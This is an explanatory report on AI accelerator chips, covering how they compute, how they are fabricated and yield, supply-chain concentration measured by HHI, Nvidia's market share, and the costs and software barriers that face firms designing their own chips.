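# Who can make AI chips: industry concentration, chip fabrication and state control, with Bitmain as a case

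## What is an AI accelerator, and how is one made?

An AI accelerator is a processor built to do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. Data centres hold accelerators by the thousand, and almost all large AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are trained and run on them. Few companies can design a competitive accelerator and even fewer can manufacture one, so governments have come to treat the chips as strategic goods. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in 2020 that AI chips trade speed and efficiency on other calculations for speed and efficiency on AI calculations.

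### Why the work is matrix multiplication

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights (the values the network has learned), adds up the products and passes a new list to the next layer. In symbols, y = Wx, where x is the incoming list, W is the table, or matrix, of weights and y is the result. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so one pass takes that many multiplications and about as many additions. When many lists are processed together, such as those for all the words of a prompt, they also form a matrix, and the layer multiplies one matrix by another. Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the computation in a neural network, according to *bitSMM* (2026), a paper on accelerator design.

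The multiplications in a neural network suit specialised hardware because most of them can be done at the same time and they reuse the same numbers. One common layout, the systolic array, is a grid of small units that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. The numbers pass between neighbouring units, so the chip fetches a weight once and uses it many times.

### Training and inference

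Training sets the network's weights. The computer runs examples through the network, measures the error, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Inference means using the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and a user expects an answer within seconds.

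Inference in a language model has two phases, called prefill and decode (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, much as in training, and the speed of its arithmetic is usually what limits how fast this phase runs. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it has to read the weights from memory again for each token. For Qwen3, a Chinese language model, *FengHuang* (2025) reports roughly 100 times more memory traffic per calculation in decode than in prefill.

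Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use the standard "roofline" rule, under which a chip's achievable speed is the smaller of its peak arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations it performs per byte fetched. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022, can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while its memory can deliver at most about 4 trillion bytes a second. It therefore needs about 240 operations per byte to stay busy. In decode for a single user, each two-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte, so more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. Operators use more of that capacity by serving many users in one batch, which lets the chip read the weights once for all of them, but it must still read each user's stored context separately.

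### Why the number of bits matters

A computer stores each number in a fixed count of bits. More bits give finer precision but require more memory, wiring and energy per multiplication. Neural networks work surprisingly well with coarse numbers, and designers have made heavy use of this. The speeds below are preliminary peak figures from Nvidia's white paper on the H100, and the last column is calculated for a model with 70 billion weights.

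| Number format | Bits stored | H100 peak, trillion operations per second | Memory for 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 32 | 60 | 280 GB |
| TF32, matrix units | 32 | 500 | 280 GB |
| FP16, matrix units | 16 | 1,000 | 140 GB |
| FP8 or INT8, matrix units | 8 | 2,000 | 70 GB |

The increase from 60 to 500 comes mainly from the chip's dedicated matrix units, which also reduce the precision of the numbers before multiplying them. After that, the speed doubles each time the number of bits is halved. Across many chips, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that TF32 is on average about 6 times as fast as plain 32-bit arithmetic, 16-bit formats about 11 times and 8-bit formats about 13 times.

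Shorter numbers also save power, much of it by reducing how much data the chip moves. Patel and Singh cite figures of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules to fetch 64 bits from off-chip memory, against a few picojoules for a calculation on the chip. Those figures describe an old manufacturing generation, but the gap has not closed in proportion since. But numbers can be shortened only so far. In models above roughly 6.7 billion weights, a few internal values grow to around a hundred times the usual size, and naive 8-bit rounding then damages the output, so software has to treat those values separately. Buyers also need to check which format an advertised speed refers to. The 50,000 trillion operations a second that Wccftech reports for Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chip, for example, are 4-bit operations.

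### GPU and ASIC

The most common AI accelerator is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. GPUs were first designed to draw images, which, like AI, requires doing the same calculation on many numbers at once, and programmers can use them for almost any parallel task. The H100 has 132 active processor blocks, each with 128 general arithmetic cores and four matrix units. The blocks are arranged in 66 pairs, only two of which can still draw graphics.

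An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, gives up that generality for one kind of task. The bitcoin-mining chip, which the Chinese firm Bitmain made before it expanded into AI, is an extreme case because it can compute only one function. AI chips are rarely this specialized, because models keep changing. The *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) finds few strictly fixed-function designs, since most customers need the same hardware to run many different models. The industry also uses "ASIC" more loosely for any accelerator designed around neural networks, the best-known being Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU.

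Patel and Singh conclude that GPUs remain the flexible default and do most training, while ASICs are worthwhile for an operator with a stable workload in very large volume. Chips are now becoming more specialised. In January 2026 Ma and Patterson wrote that nobody had designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference. In April Google announced two chips, which Vahdat describes in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. The TPU 8t has more arithmetic capacity for training, and the TPU 8i has more memory bandwidth for inference. Each can still do the other's job, but less efficiently.

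### From a design file to a wafer

Making an accelerator involves several kinds of company. The process starts at a fabless firm, which designs chips and pays others to manufacture them. Its engineers describe the circuit in a specialised programming language. They then use electronic design automation software, licensed from another group of companies, to turn the description into logic gates, place each gate on the silicon, route the wires between them and check for errors. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so nobody could do this by hand. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry. The firm sends out the finished design as a file.

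A foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, makes the chip from the file. TSMC in Taiwan is the most important foundry for AI. The foundry starts with a wafer, a polished silicon disc 300 millimetres across, and builds the chip on it in layers. Each layer's pattern comes from a master plate called a mask, and a lithography machine projects that pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines then etch away material, deposit new material or alter the silicon's electrical properties, and the process repeats for the next layer. A finished wafer has dozens of layers and takes months to make. Specialist equipment makers supply the machines, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) names ASML and Applied Materials among them.

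The finest layers of advanced chips call for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the most advanced of the older deep-ultraviolet machines, so it can print finer lines in one exposure. A foundry without EUV can approach the same density by printing a single layer in several passes with several masks, but each extra pass adds cost and another chance of misalignment. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI*, a page on its 7 nm processes, credits EUV with fewer masking layers and better control over variation.

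Foundries sell their technology in generations called process nodes, with names such as 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm. The number once matched the length of a transistor's gate, but it no longer measures anything. On the industry's roadmap, neighbouring gates in a "5 nm" process are about 51 nm apart, and the finest wires are about 30 nm apart. *The Node Is Nonsense*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, describes proposals to replace the label with spacings like these. A smaller number still means a newer and usually better process. TSMC advertises that its 7 nm process fits three times as much logic into a given area as its 16 nm process and uses up to 55% less power.

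### Yield

A wafer holds many copies of the chip, and a saw cuts it into separate dies. Some dies do not work because a particle or flaw has ruined part of the circuit. The share that work is called the yield.

The simplest model assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random and independently, at a density of D per unit area. A die of area A then catches A·D defects on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance that it catches none:

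Y = exp(−A·D)

At a defect density of D = 0.1 per square centimetre, a die of 1 cm² yields exp(−0.1), or about 90%, while a die of 8 cm², close to the size of the H100, yields exp(−0.8), or about 45%. Fewer of the larger dies also fit on a wafer. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) counts 72 whole dies of the H100's size on one wafer, of which about 32 would be flawless at this defect density. The same wafer has room for roughly 640 dies of 1 cm², of which about 580 would work, or some eighteen times as many.

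The defect rate in this example is illustrative because foundries seldom publish current rates, but its order of magnitude is realistic. AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* gives 0.09 defects per square centimetre for TSMC's 7 nm process in 2019, and Cerebras uses a reported 0.1 for 5 nm. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that TSMC compared the defect rate of its 2 nm process with those of earlier nodes but didn't give a figure.

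The Poisson formula somewhat underestimates the yield of real wafers, because defects tend to cluster and several defects on one die ruin only that die. Engineers therefore often use the negative binomial model, Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means stronger clustering. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) describes this model as the more realistic of the two. With α = 2, it gives a yield of 51% for the 8 cm² die.

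Salvaging faulty dies makes a bigger difference. Nvidia prints 144 processor blocks on the H100 die but sells the chip with only 132 or 114 switched on, so it can still sell a die with a few faulty blocks. Cerebras, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a wafer-sized chip, cautions that memory and wiring may take up as much as half of a large die. If they take up half, and only defects in the other half can be worked around, the average number of fatal defects per die falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the yield rises from 45% to exp(−0.4), or about 67%. Designers can also build spares into the memory and wiring, so 45% is better read as the share of perfect dies than as the share a firm can sell.

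The lithography machine also limits die size. A standard machine exposes a field of 33 by 26 mm, or 858 mm², and the H100 takes up 814 mm² of that. Designers can exceed the limit by joining several dies. Nvidia's Rubin joins two, each about as large as the machine can print. Some designers also split a chip that would have fitted, as in the 800 mm² test case of *CATCH* (2025), a tool for estimating chip costs. Two 400 mm² dies contain as much silicon as one 800 mm² die, but the manufacturer can test each die before joining them and use only the good ones, so a defect wastes half as much silicon.

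### Memory, packaging and the data centre

The processor die needs memory close by because decode depends on fast access to it. Memory manufacturers, a separate industry from the foundries, supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and connected vertically through the silicon. Ma and Patterson report that an HBM3 stack delivers up to 819 gigabytes a second, and an HBM4 stack, new in 2026, up to 2,048. Taller stacks are harder to make. The price per gigabyte of HBM rose 1.35-fold between 2023 and 2025, while that of ordinary memory fell.

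Each memory stack has a thousand or more data connections, too many and too fine for an ordinary circuit board. In the usual form of advanced packaging, the packaging firm instead sets the processor and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries only fine wiring, and attaches the assembly to a base. TSMC does this itself under the name CoWoS, and specialist assembly and test companies do similar work. The interposer does not need a new process node, and *CarbonPATH* (2026) prices it as one more die on an old 65 nm process. Bonding is the risky step because a bad joint can ruin parts that had already passed their tests.

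*Sangam* (2025), a paper proposing a different memory design, estimates what the parts of an H100 cost: $486 for the processor die, $408 for the interposer, $500 for assembly and $1,760 for each of six memory stacks, or $12,324 in total including failed assemblies. The memory price is an assumption and looks high, at about $110 a gigabyte, so the total is unreliable. The finding that memory is the largest cost is more reliable, because even at a sixth of that price, the memory would cost more than three times as much as the processor die.

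Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then combine accelerators with ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and cooling. An H100 server board carries four or eight of the chips, and in the eight-chip version any two can exchange 900 gigabytes a second. The finished servers go to data centre operators, most often cloud companies that use the computing power themselves or rent it out by the hour. Data centre systems can be far larger than a single server. Google, for example, links up to 9,600 of its TPU 8t chips into one liquid-cooled system. Vahdat describes electric power as a binding constraint alongside the supply of chips, so a company that already has accelerators may still have to wait for a building that can run them.

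## How concentrated is each step of the supply chain?

An accelerator passes through several industries before it reaches a data centre, and they differ greatly in how many suppliers a buyer can choose from. Economists usually compare such industries with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. They take each firm's market share in per cent, square it and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

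A market with a single firm scores 100² = 10,000, and one with a hundred firms of 1% each scores 100. Squaring the shares gives large firms disproportionate weight. One firm with 40% adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally large firms that would produce the same value, so an index of 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, or about five and a half equal firms. Until 2023 the threshold was 2,500. They use the threshold to screen mergers, so a firm that pushes the index above it without buying a rival does not break a rule.

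### From AI models back to lithography

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the index to the whole chain, from AI models back to raw minerals. Advanced packaging is the simplest case. TrendForce, a market research firm, puts TSMC's share at about 90%, which gives an index of 90² = 8,100. Akimitsu leaves out suppliers that a source does not list individually, so the firms that share the other 10% add nothing. Including them would make little difference, since even a single rival with the entire 10% would raise the index only to 8,200.

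Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply all high-bandwidth memory, and the largest has about 57% of the market. Akimitsu doesn't give the other two shares, but if they are equal, at 21.5% each, the squares of the three shares add up to roughly 4,174, the value in the paper. Shares of 30% and 13% would give 4,318. The total depends mostly on the largest share, which contributes 3,249.

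The table gives Akimitsu's figures as of July 2026. The fourth column divides 10,000 by the index.

| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equal firms | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19%, one firm | about 1,150 | 8.7 | Traffic on one platform |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63%, three firms | 1,410 | 7.1 | Revenue |
| Chip-design software | 74%, three firms | 2,030 | 4.9 | Market research |
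| High-bandwidth memory | 57%, one firm | 4,174 | 2.4 | Market research |
| Advanced packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 | Market research |
| EUV lithography | 100%, ASML | about 10,000 | 1.0 | Only one maker exists |
| AI accelerators | 86%, one firm | none given | | Analyst estimate |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | 92%, Taiwan | none given | | Report from 2021 |
| Silicon wafers | 90%, five firms | none given | | Analyst estimate |
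| Chipmaking equipment | 70%, five firms | none given | | Market research |

If anything, Akimitsu's conventions lower the index. Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of unlisted suppliers and measures shares against the market total that the source publishes, or against the sum of the listed suppliers if that is larger. For minerals, later editions of the official statistics replace earlier ones. Each figure has one of four confidence labels: "measured" for an official count, "derived" for a calculation from measured parts, "modeled" for an estimate with stated assumptions, and "proxy" for a substitute with a known gap.

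The two lowest values in the table are proxies. The figure for model use comes from OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to many companies' models, so it excludes people who use chatbots directly. Chinese developers had about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026, which suggests that its users are unusual. The cloud figure covers revenue from all cloud services. Ownership of AI hardware is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (the largest cloud and data-centre operators) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

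Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises upstream, from the finished model towards the raw inputs. The six steps with an index follow that order, but the others fit less well. If the top five firms in each step are about equal in size, chipmaking equipment scores 980 and silicon wafers 1,620, both below the US threshold. Akimitsu calls both steps near-chokepoints, but a five-firm share isn't enough to show this. Copper mining, further upstream, scores only 1,206. The pattern is stronger in mineral refining, where China's 99% share of gallium production gives an index of 9,804.

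The packaging figure may depend on how the market is defined. Akimitsu labels it "advanced packaging (CoWoS)", after TSMC's own version. A wider definition would include more work by specialist assembly firms, which would probably lower TSMC's share.

Measured concentration also depends on whether one counts firms or countries. The index for the most capable AI models was around 490 in 2025 when counted by developer. It was much higher when counted by the developer's country, at 2,977 in 2023 and 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, because American and Chinese organisations build most of these models. The 92% for leading-edge fabrication is also a country's share. Akimitsu lists it among 2025 market figures but credits it to a 2021 CSET report, and the leading edge has since moved two process generations, from 5 nm to 2 nm. The figure is good evidence that Taiwan dominated advanced fabrication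 around 2020, but it may not reflect Taiwan's share now.

### Nvidia's share: revenue or computing capacity?

Akimitsu says one firm, evidently Nvidia, has a share of about 86% in AI accelerators, but does not say whether this is measured by revenue, chips or computing capacity. Press figures are similar and equally vague. For example, Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article about Nvidia's competitors on a Chinese business news site, puts the share at about 90%.

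Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, measures capacity. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips delivered. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a sponsored graphic, uses the same unit for the last quarter of 2025:

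| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped, Q4 2025 | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

These shares give an HHI of about 4,820, or roughly two equal firms, whereas a share of 86% gives at least 7,396.

Both figures for Nvidia may be right. In 2025 Google and Amazon mostly kept their chips in their own data centres, where they used them or rented out time on them, so an analyst who counts only chips sold to other companies would leave these two out. Nvidia's share of the remaining shipments rises to 89%, and the index to about 8,020. Nvidia's share also tends to be higher when measured by revenue than by computing capacity, because Nvidia keeps a gross margin of around 75%, while Google pays its manufacturing partner, Broadcom, closer to production cost.

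The capacity figures are estimates as well. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue from AI computing, $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, among chip models and then divides by estimated prices. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a partial check when he disclosed that the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips, its 2025 generation, outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. Google doesn't disclose volumes, so Epoch AI estimates them from Broadcom's revenue, the estimated cost of making each chip and Broadcom's likely margin.

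Most of Epoch AI's error ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. If the range for Google is that wide and the other estimates are right, its share could be anywhere from 16% to 29%. Peak 8-bit speed also leaves out memory bandwidth, which often determines how fast a chip can answer users.

Broadcom's shipments of Google chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If that trend continued from the end of 2025, the third-quarter total was around 9 million H100-equivalents, and Google's share was still about 22%.

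### Who depends on whom

Market shares for each step leave out the links between companies. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues tried to map those links from public documents in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). They started with 36 organisations that provide large AI models and searched Google for each one's deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract relationships from the more than 13,000 documents they collected, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. After they merged duplicate names and dropped organisations that rarely appeared, the network had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. They checked 50 relationships by hand and found that 45 were correct in every field, four had sources they could no longer check, and one had the wrong status.

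Google has the most links in the network, at 1,345, followed by Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). Cen and colleagues also ranked organisations by the direction of supply, using a score called SpringRank that is high for those that mostly supply others and low for those that mostly buy. TSMC ranks first on this score, ahead of the chip designer Groq and several companies that rent out computing power. Government agencies and large corporate customers rank last.

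To look for chokepoints, the researchers sorted the network into communities of closely linked organisations and counted each organisation's partners outside its own community. They reasoned that the failure of an organisation with many outside partners would spread furthest. Among computing hardware links, Nvidia has 165 such partners, AMD 48, and Microsoft and Google 46 each. TSMC is eighth with 27, and ASML is not in the top ten.

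That ranking is hard to reconcile with Akimitsu's, in which ASML and TSMC hold the tightest positions. Counting partners is a good way to find companies with many dealings, but it can miss the ones nobody can replace, because a sole supplier may have very few customers. ASML has few links because it sells EUV machines to a handful of chipmakers, yet every chip made with EUV depends on it.

The search method also shaped the results. The fifteen most connected organisations were all on the starting list or belong to a company that was. Nvidia was on the list, while AMD, TSMC and ASML were not, which probably inflates Nvidia's lead in hardware. The researchers searched in English, with San Francisco as the location, and could not see private contracts. They acknowledge that coverage is densest around large model developers. TSMC's first place on SpringRank is less affected by the starting list,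 since TSMC was not on it, but fuller coverage of its suppliers might place some of them above it.

Cen and colleagues also calculate an HHI, but they define a firm's share as its share of documented relationships, so their values are not comparable with market-share figures. On the usual scale, hardware scores 540, models 360 and data 260. Like Akimitsu, they find hardware more concentrated than models. They conclude that concentration has been rising, which is supported by increases in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality between organisations, and in the share of links held by the top tenth. They also mistakenly cite a rising reciprocal of the HHI, which indicates falling concentration. These measures can move in opposite directions when many small organisations join a network, so the trend remains uncertain.

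### Does a high share mean market power?

Akimitsu takes up a warning that several economists issued in 2019 against inferring market power from concentration alone. Carl Shapiro argued that an efficient firm may have won its customers through competition, and Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton called for studies of individual industries. Whether concentration is rising or falling can also depend on how the market is defined. One study of the United States found that concentration in product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. Another found that the median concentration index in narrowly defined product markets fell between 1994 and 2019.

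Akimitsu replies that a concentration index misleads when the market is defined too broadly, but that each layer here is a single production step with few or no ready substitutes, so a high value reflects a real bottleneck. This argument is most convincing for EUV lithography, although even there repeated passes on older machines are a partial substitute. It is weaker for accelerators, whose index is 4,820 or 8,020 depending on whether Google's and Amazon's chips count as substitutes for Nvidia's. For a customer who rents computing power by the hour, they may well count.

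The reply also does not address Shapiro's point about efficiency. TSMC may have most of the packaging market because its process works best. Akimitsu concedes that a firm with a large share may not have power over prices if new firms can enter easily or the buyer is also powerful. Profit margins are more direct evidence of that power. Huxiu reports that Nvidia's gross margin of 75% is about 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's. This suggests that Nvidia has considerable freedom to set prices, although gross margin does not subtract the cost of research and development.

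### Higher prices or lost supply

A sole supplier can hurt its customers by charging more or by not delivering. Akimitsu uses a standard result from cost theory to work out which matters more. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input and x the quantity of that input in each unit. The input's share of the cost is then

θ = p·x / C

and a 1% rise in p raises C by θ per cent. Suppose an input accounts for 0.1% of a chip's cost. If its price rises tenfold and the manufacturer keeps using the same amount, the chip costs 0.9% more. If the input disappears and nothing can replace it, the manufacturer cannot make the chip at any price. Akimitsu concludes that cheap inputs such as gallium threaten the AI industry through lost supply and hardly at all through price.

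The argument depends on supply stopping almost completely. After a partial cut, chipmakers can afford to outbid other users for what is left, because the input is a small share of their costs.

It also applies much better to minerals than to memory. By *Sangam*'s figures for the H100, memory makes up more than half of the production cost even at a sixth of the assumed price, so doubling the price of memory would raise that cost by more than half. The three memory makers can therefore put pressure on accelerator designers by raising prices as well as by withholding supply, though a designer with Nvidia's margins could absorb some of the increase.

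Akimitsu also argues that, at the most concentrated steps, governments have to rely on export controls and on subsidies for new capacity. Competition authorities can block a merger between cloud companies, but they cannot create a second maker of EUV machines or order a foreign state to export a metal.

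## Who can design an advanced accelerator, and what keeps others out?

Chip design is easier to enter than lithography or packaging, because a designer can pay TSMC to make its chips and another company to do much of the engineering. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main segments of AI hardware as oligopolies with high barriers to entry, most evidently in manufacturing. In design, the barriers are mainly cost, software, networking and access to scarce parts. Companies that spend billions of dollars a year on accelerators can overcome these barriers, and several have done so.

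### The designers outside China

Nvidia and AMD are merchant sellers, meaning they design accelerators to sell to other companies. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, combines Rubin GPUs with an ordinary processor called Vera. The system brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). AMD's competing GPUs are called Instinct.

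Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design accelerators mainly for their own data centres, although Google now sells some of its chips. OpenAI joined them in June 2026 with Jalapeño, a chip for inference only. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design with some help from Broadcom.

Design partners turn a customer's architecture into a chip that a foundry can make, and Broadcom is the largest of them. heise's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* describes Broadcom as involved in accelerators for all the hyperscalers. Broadcom reportedly worked with Google on the TPU 8t, while MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, took the lead on the TPU 8i. heise suggests that dividing the work strengthens Google's negotiating position. Alchip, a Taipei firm with 574 employees in 2023, offers similar services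 on a smaller scale, including physical layout, package design and ordering from the foundry.

Among the start-ups, Cerebras has won large customers for its wafer-sized chip. OpenAI is one, and Oracle plans to install the chips in its cloud, according to CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026). Etched, founded in 2022, announced a chip called Sohu that runs only transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Groq, which also made inference chips, licensed its technology to Nvidia in December 2025, and its founder joined Nvidia.

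| Designer | Kind | Recent chip | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Merchant | Rubin (2026) | TSMC, 3 nm |
| AMD | Merchant | Instinct MI350 series (2025) | TSMC, 3 nm |
| Google | Cloud company | TPU 8t and 8i (2026) | TSMC, reportedly 2 nm |
| Amazon | Cloud company | Trainium3 (2025) | TSMC, 3 nm |
| Microsoft | Cloud company | Maia 200 (2026) | TSMC, 3 nm |
| Meta | Own data centres | MTIA series | TSMC |
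| OpenAI | AI developer | Jalapeño (2026) | TSMC, 3 nm |
| Cerebras | Start-up | WSE-3 (2024) | TSMC, 5 nm |
| Etched | Start-up | Sohu (announced 2024) | TSMC, 4 nm |

TSMC makes every chip in the table, so a buyer who switches from one designer to another still depends on the same foundry.

### Design cost and time

Designing a chip costs about the same whether the firm makes a thousand or a million of them. The money pays for engineers, design software, licensed circuit blocks, test chips and masks. Industry estimates usually put a set of masks for a leading-edge process in the tens of millions of dollars, and if engineers find an error after manufacture, the firm may have to buy some of the masks again.

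Few companies publish the full cost of a design. Etched raised $120 million in June 2024 to get its first chip made, which gives some idea of the lower end. At the upper end, Nvidia had operating expenses of $9.2 billion in the quarter to October 2026, though these also cover software, networking, sales and many other products.

Time is also a barrier, since a chip can be out of date before it ships. A high-performance chip on a leading-edge process usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, when the designer sends the finished file to the foundry, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. OpenAI and Broadcom took Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out in nine months. All About Circuits reports that OpenAI attributes this speed to close work between its software engineers and Broadcom, and to help from its own AI models.

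Yicai (2026), in *谷歌加速挑战英伟达？*, reports that Google's AI tools have also cut parts of chip layout from weeks to hours. Design is becoming less of a barrier, at least for companies with strong AI models and an experienced partner. But faster design does not shorten the months a wafer spends in the foundry or reduce the price of memory.

### When a custom chip pays for itself

A company that designs its own chip swaps a high price per chip for a large fixed cost. If F is the fixed cost, p the price of a bought chip and c the unit cost of the company's own, the number of chips needed to break even is

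N = F / (p − c)

Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* estimates that about 1.5 million GPUs at a planned data centre campus in Ohio would bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, including its share of the surrounding processors, networking and other equipment. If Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 75% applies, a GPU and its share of that equipment cost Nvidia about $25,000 when they sell for $100,000.

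For F, take an illustrative $1 billion to cover design, masks and the first years of software. A buyer who could match Nvidia's product at Nvidia's cost would need

N = $1,000,000,000 / ($100,000 − $25,000) ≈ 13,300 chips

to break even. At Nvidia's prices that many GPUs would cost $1.3 billion, which is within reach of quite a few companies.

Most newcomers would do worse. The design partner takes a margin, small orders get worse terms, and a first chip may do less work than the best GPU. Suppose the company's own chip costs $40,000, again including its share of the system, and does half the work of the GPU. The company then needs two chips to replace one GPU, so it spends $80,000 and saves only $20,000. It has to replace 50,000 GPUs to recover its billion dollars.

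| GPUs replaced | Cost if bought from Nvidia | Saving before fixed cost | Gain or loss after fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.1 billion | $0.02 billion | −$0.98 billion |
| 50,000 | $5 billion | $1 billion | 0 |
| 500,000 | $50 billion | $10 billion | +$9 billion |

A university or an ordinary business spends far less than the amount in the middle row, and the hyperscalers spend far more. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia's sales to hyperscale customers were $60.1 billion in the quarter to October 2026. That is twelve times the break-even spending in this example.

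The result depends heavily on Nvidia's price. If Nvidia lowered it to $80,000, the saving would disappear and no volume would be enough, yet Nvidia would still have a gross margin of about 69%. A custom chip is therefore partly a bet that Nvidia will keep its prices high. But a large customer with a working alternative can also use it to bargain for a discount on GPUs, which may save the customer more than making its own chips does.

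Designers can also spread the fixed cost by finding other users for their chips. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* says Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of the Jalapeño chips, and Oracle plans to install some too. Google spreads its fixed cost by selling TPUs to other companies.

The formula leaves out electricity. An operator whose building has a fixed power supply may care more about how much work a chip does per watt than about its price. Vahdat reports that Google's 2026 TPUs do up to twice as much work per watt as the previous generation. For such an operator, a custom chip could pay off at a lower volume if it is more efficient than the GPU it replaces.

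### CUDA and the cost of switching

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Programmers use it to write kernels, short routines that the GPU runs in thousands of parallel copies on different data. Nvidia also supplies libraries of kernels tuned for common operations such as matrix multiplication.

Most AI developers work in a framework such as PyTorch, which breaks a neural network into operations and calls a kernel for each, so they never write kernels themselves. Since Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, developers have built up a large stock of code, tutorials and bug fixes for Nvidia chips. Yicai counts this software among Nvidia's main advantages, because a company that moves to other hardware often has to pay to adapt its programs.

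Getting a program to run on another chip is easier than getting it to run fast. In October 2026 Google released TorchTPU, open-source software that lets PyTorch code run on TPUs without a rewrite and works with models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Making the code fast can take much longer, because a kernel that suits the memory sizes and matrix units of one chip may leave much of another idle. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google's TPU Moment*, notes that OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to lead the optimisation of its models for TPUs.

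The switching cost matters least to a company that runs a few models at enormous scale. OpenAI designed Jalapeño around the kernels and data movements that its own models use most, so it doesn't have to support other companies' software. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It can spread the cost of engineering for all three over a huge volume of computing, just as a chip designer spreads F.

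A start-up that sells to many customers has a harder problem, because each may bring different code. Etched avoids much of this problem by supporting only transformers. At the launch in 2024, it said that a server with eight Sohu chips would produce more than 500,000 tokens a second on a 70-billion-weight model, compared with about 23,000 for eight H100s. This specialisation is risky because the chip has no other use if developers abandon transformers.

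Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia would then own a site that developers also use to find models for competing hardware.

### Links between chips

A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so operators divide it among many. The chips must exchange partial results after each step of the calculation, and the faster ones wait for the slowest. A newcomer's chip that matches a GPU when used alone can still perform much worse in a group if the connections between chips are poor.

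Google's TPU 8t uses a 3D torus, a grid in which each chip connects to six neighbours and the two ends of each row are joined. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between. If 1,152 chips formed a block of 8 by 12 by 12, the longest route would take 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 hops. This layout works well for training, which moves large volumes of data and can tolerate some delay.

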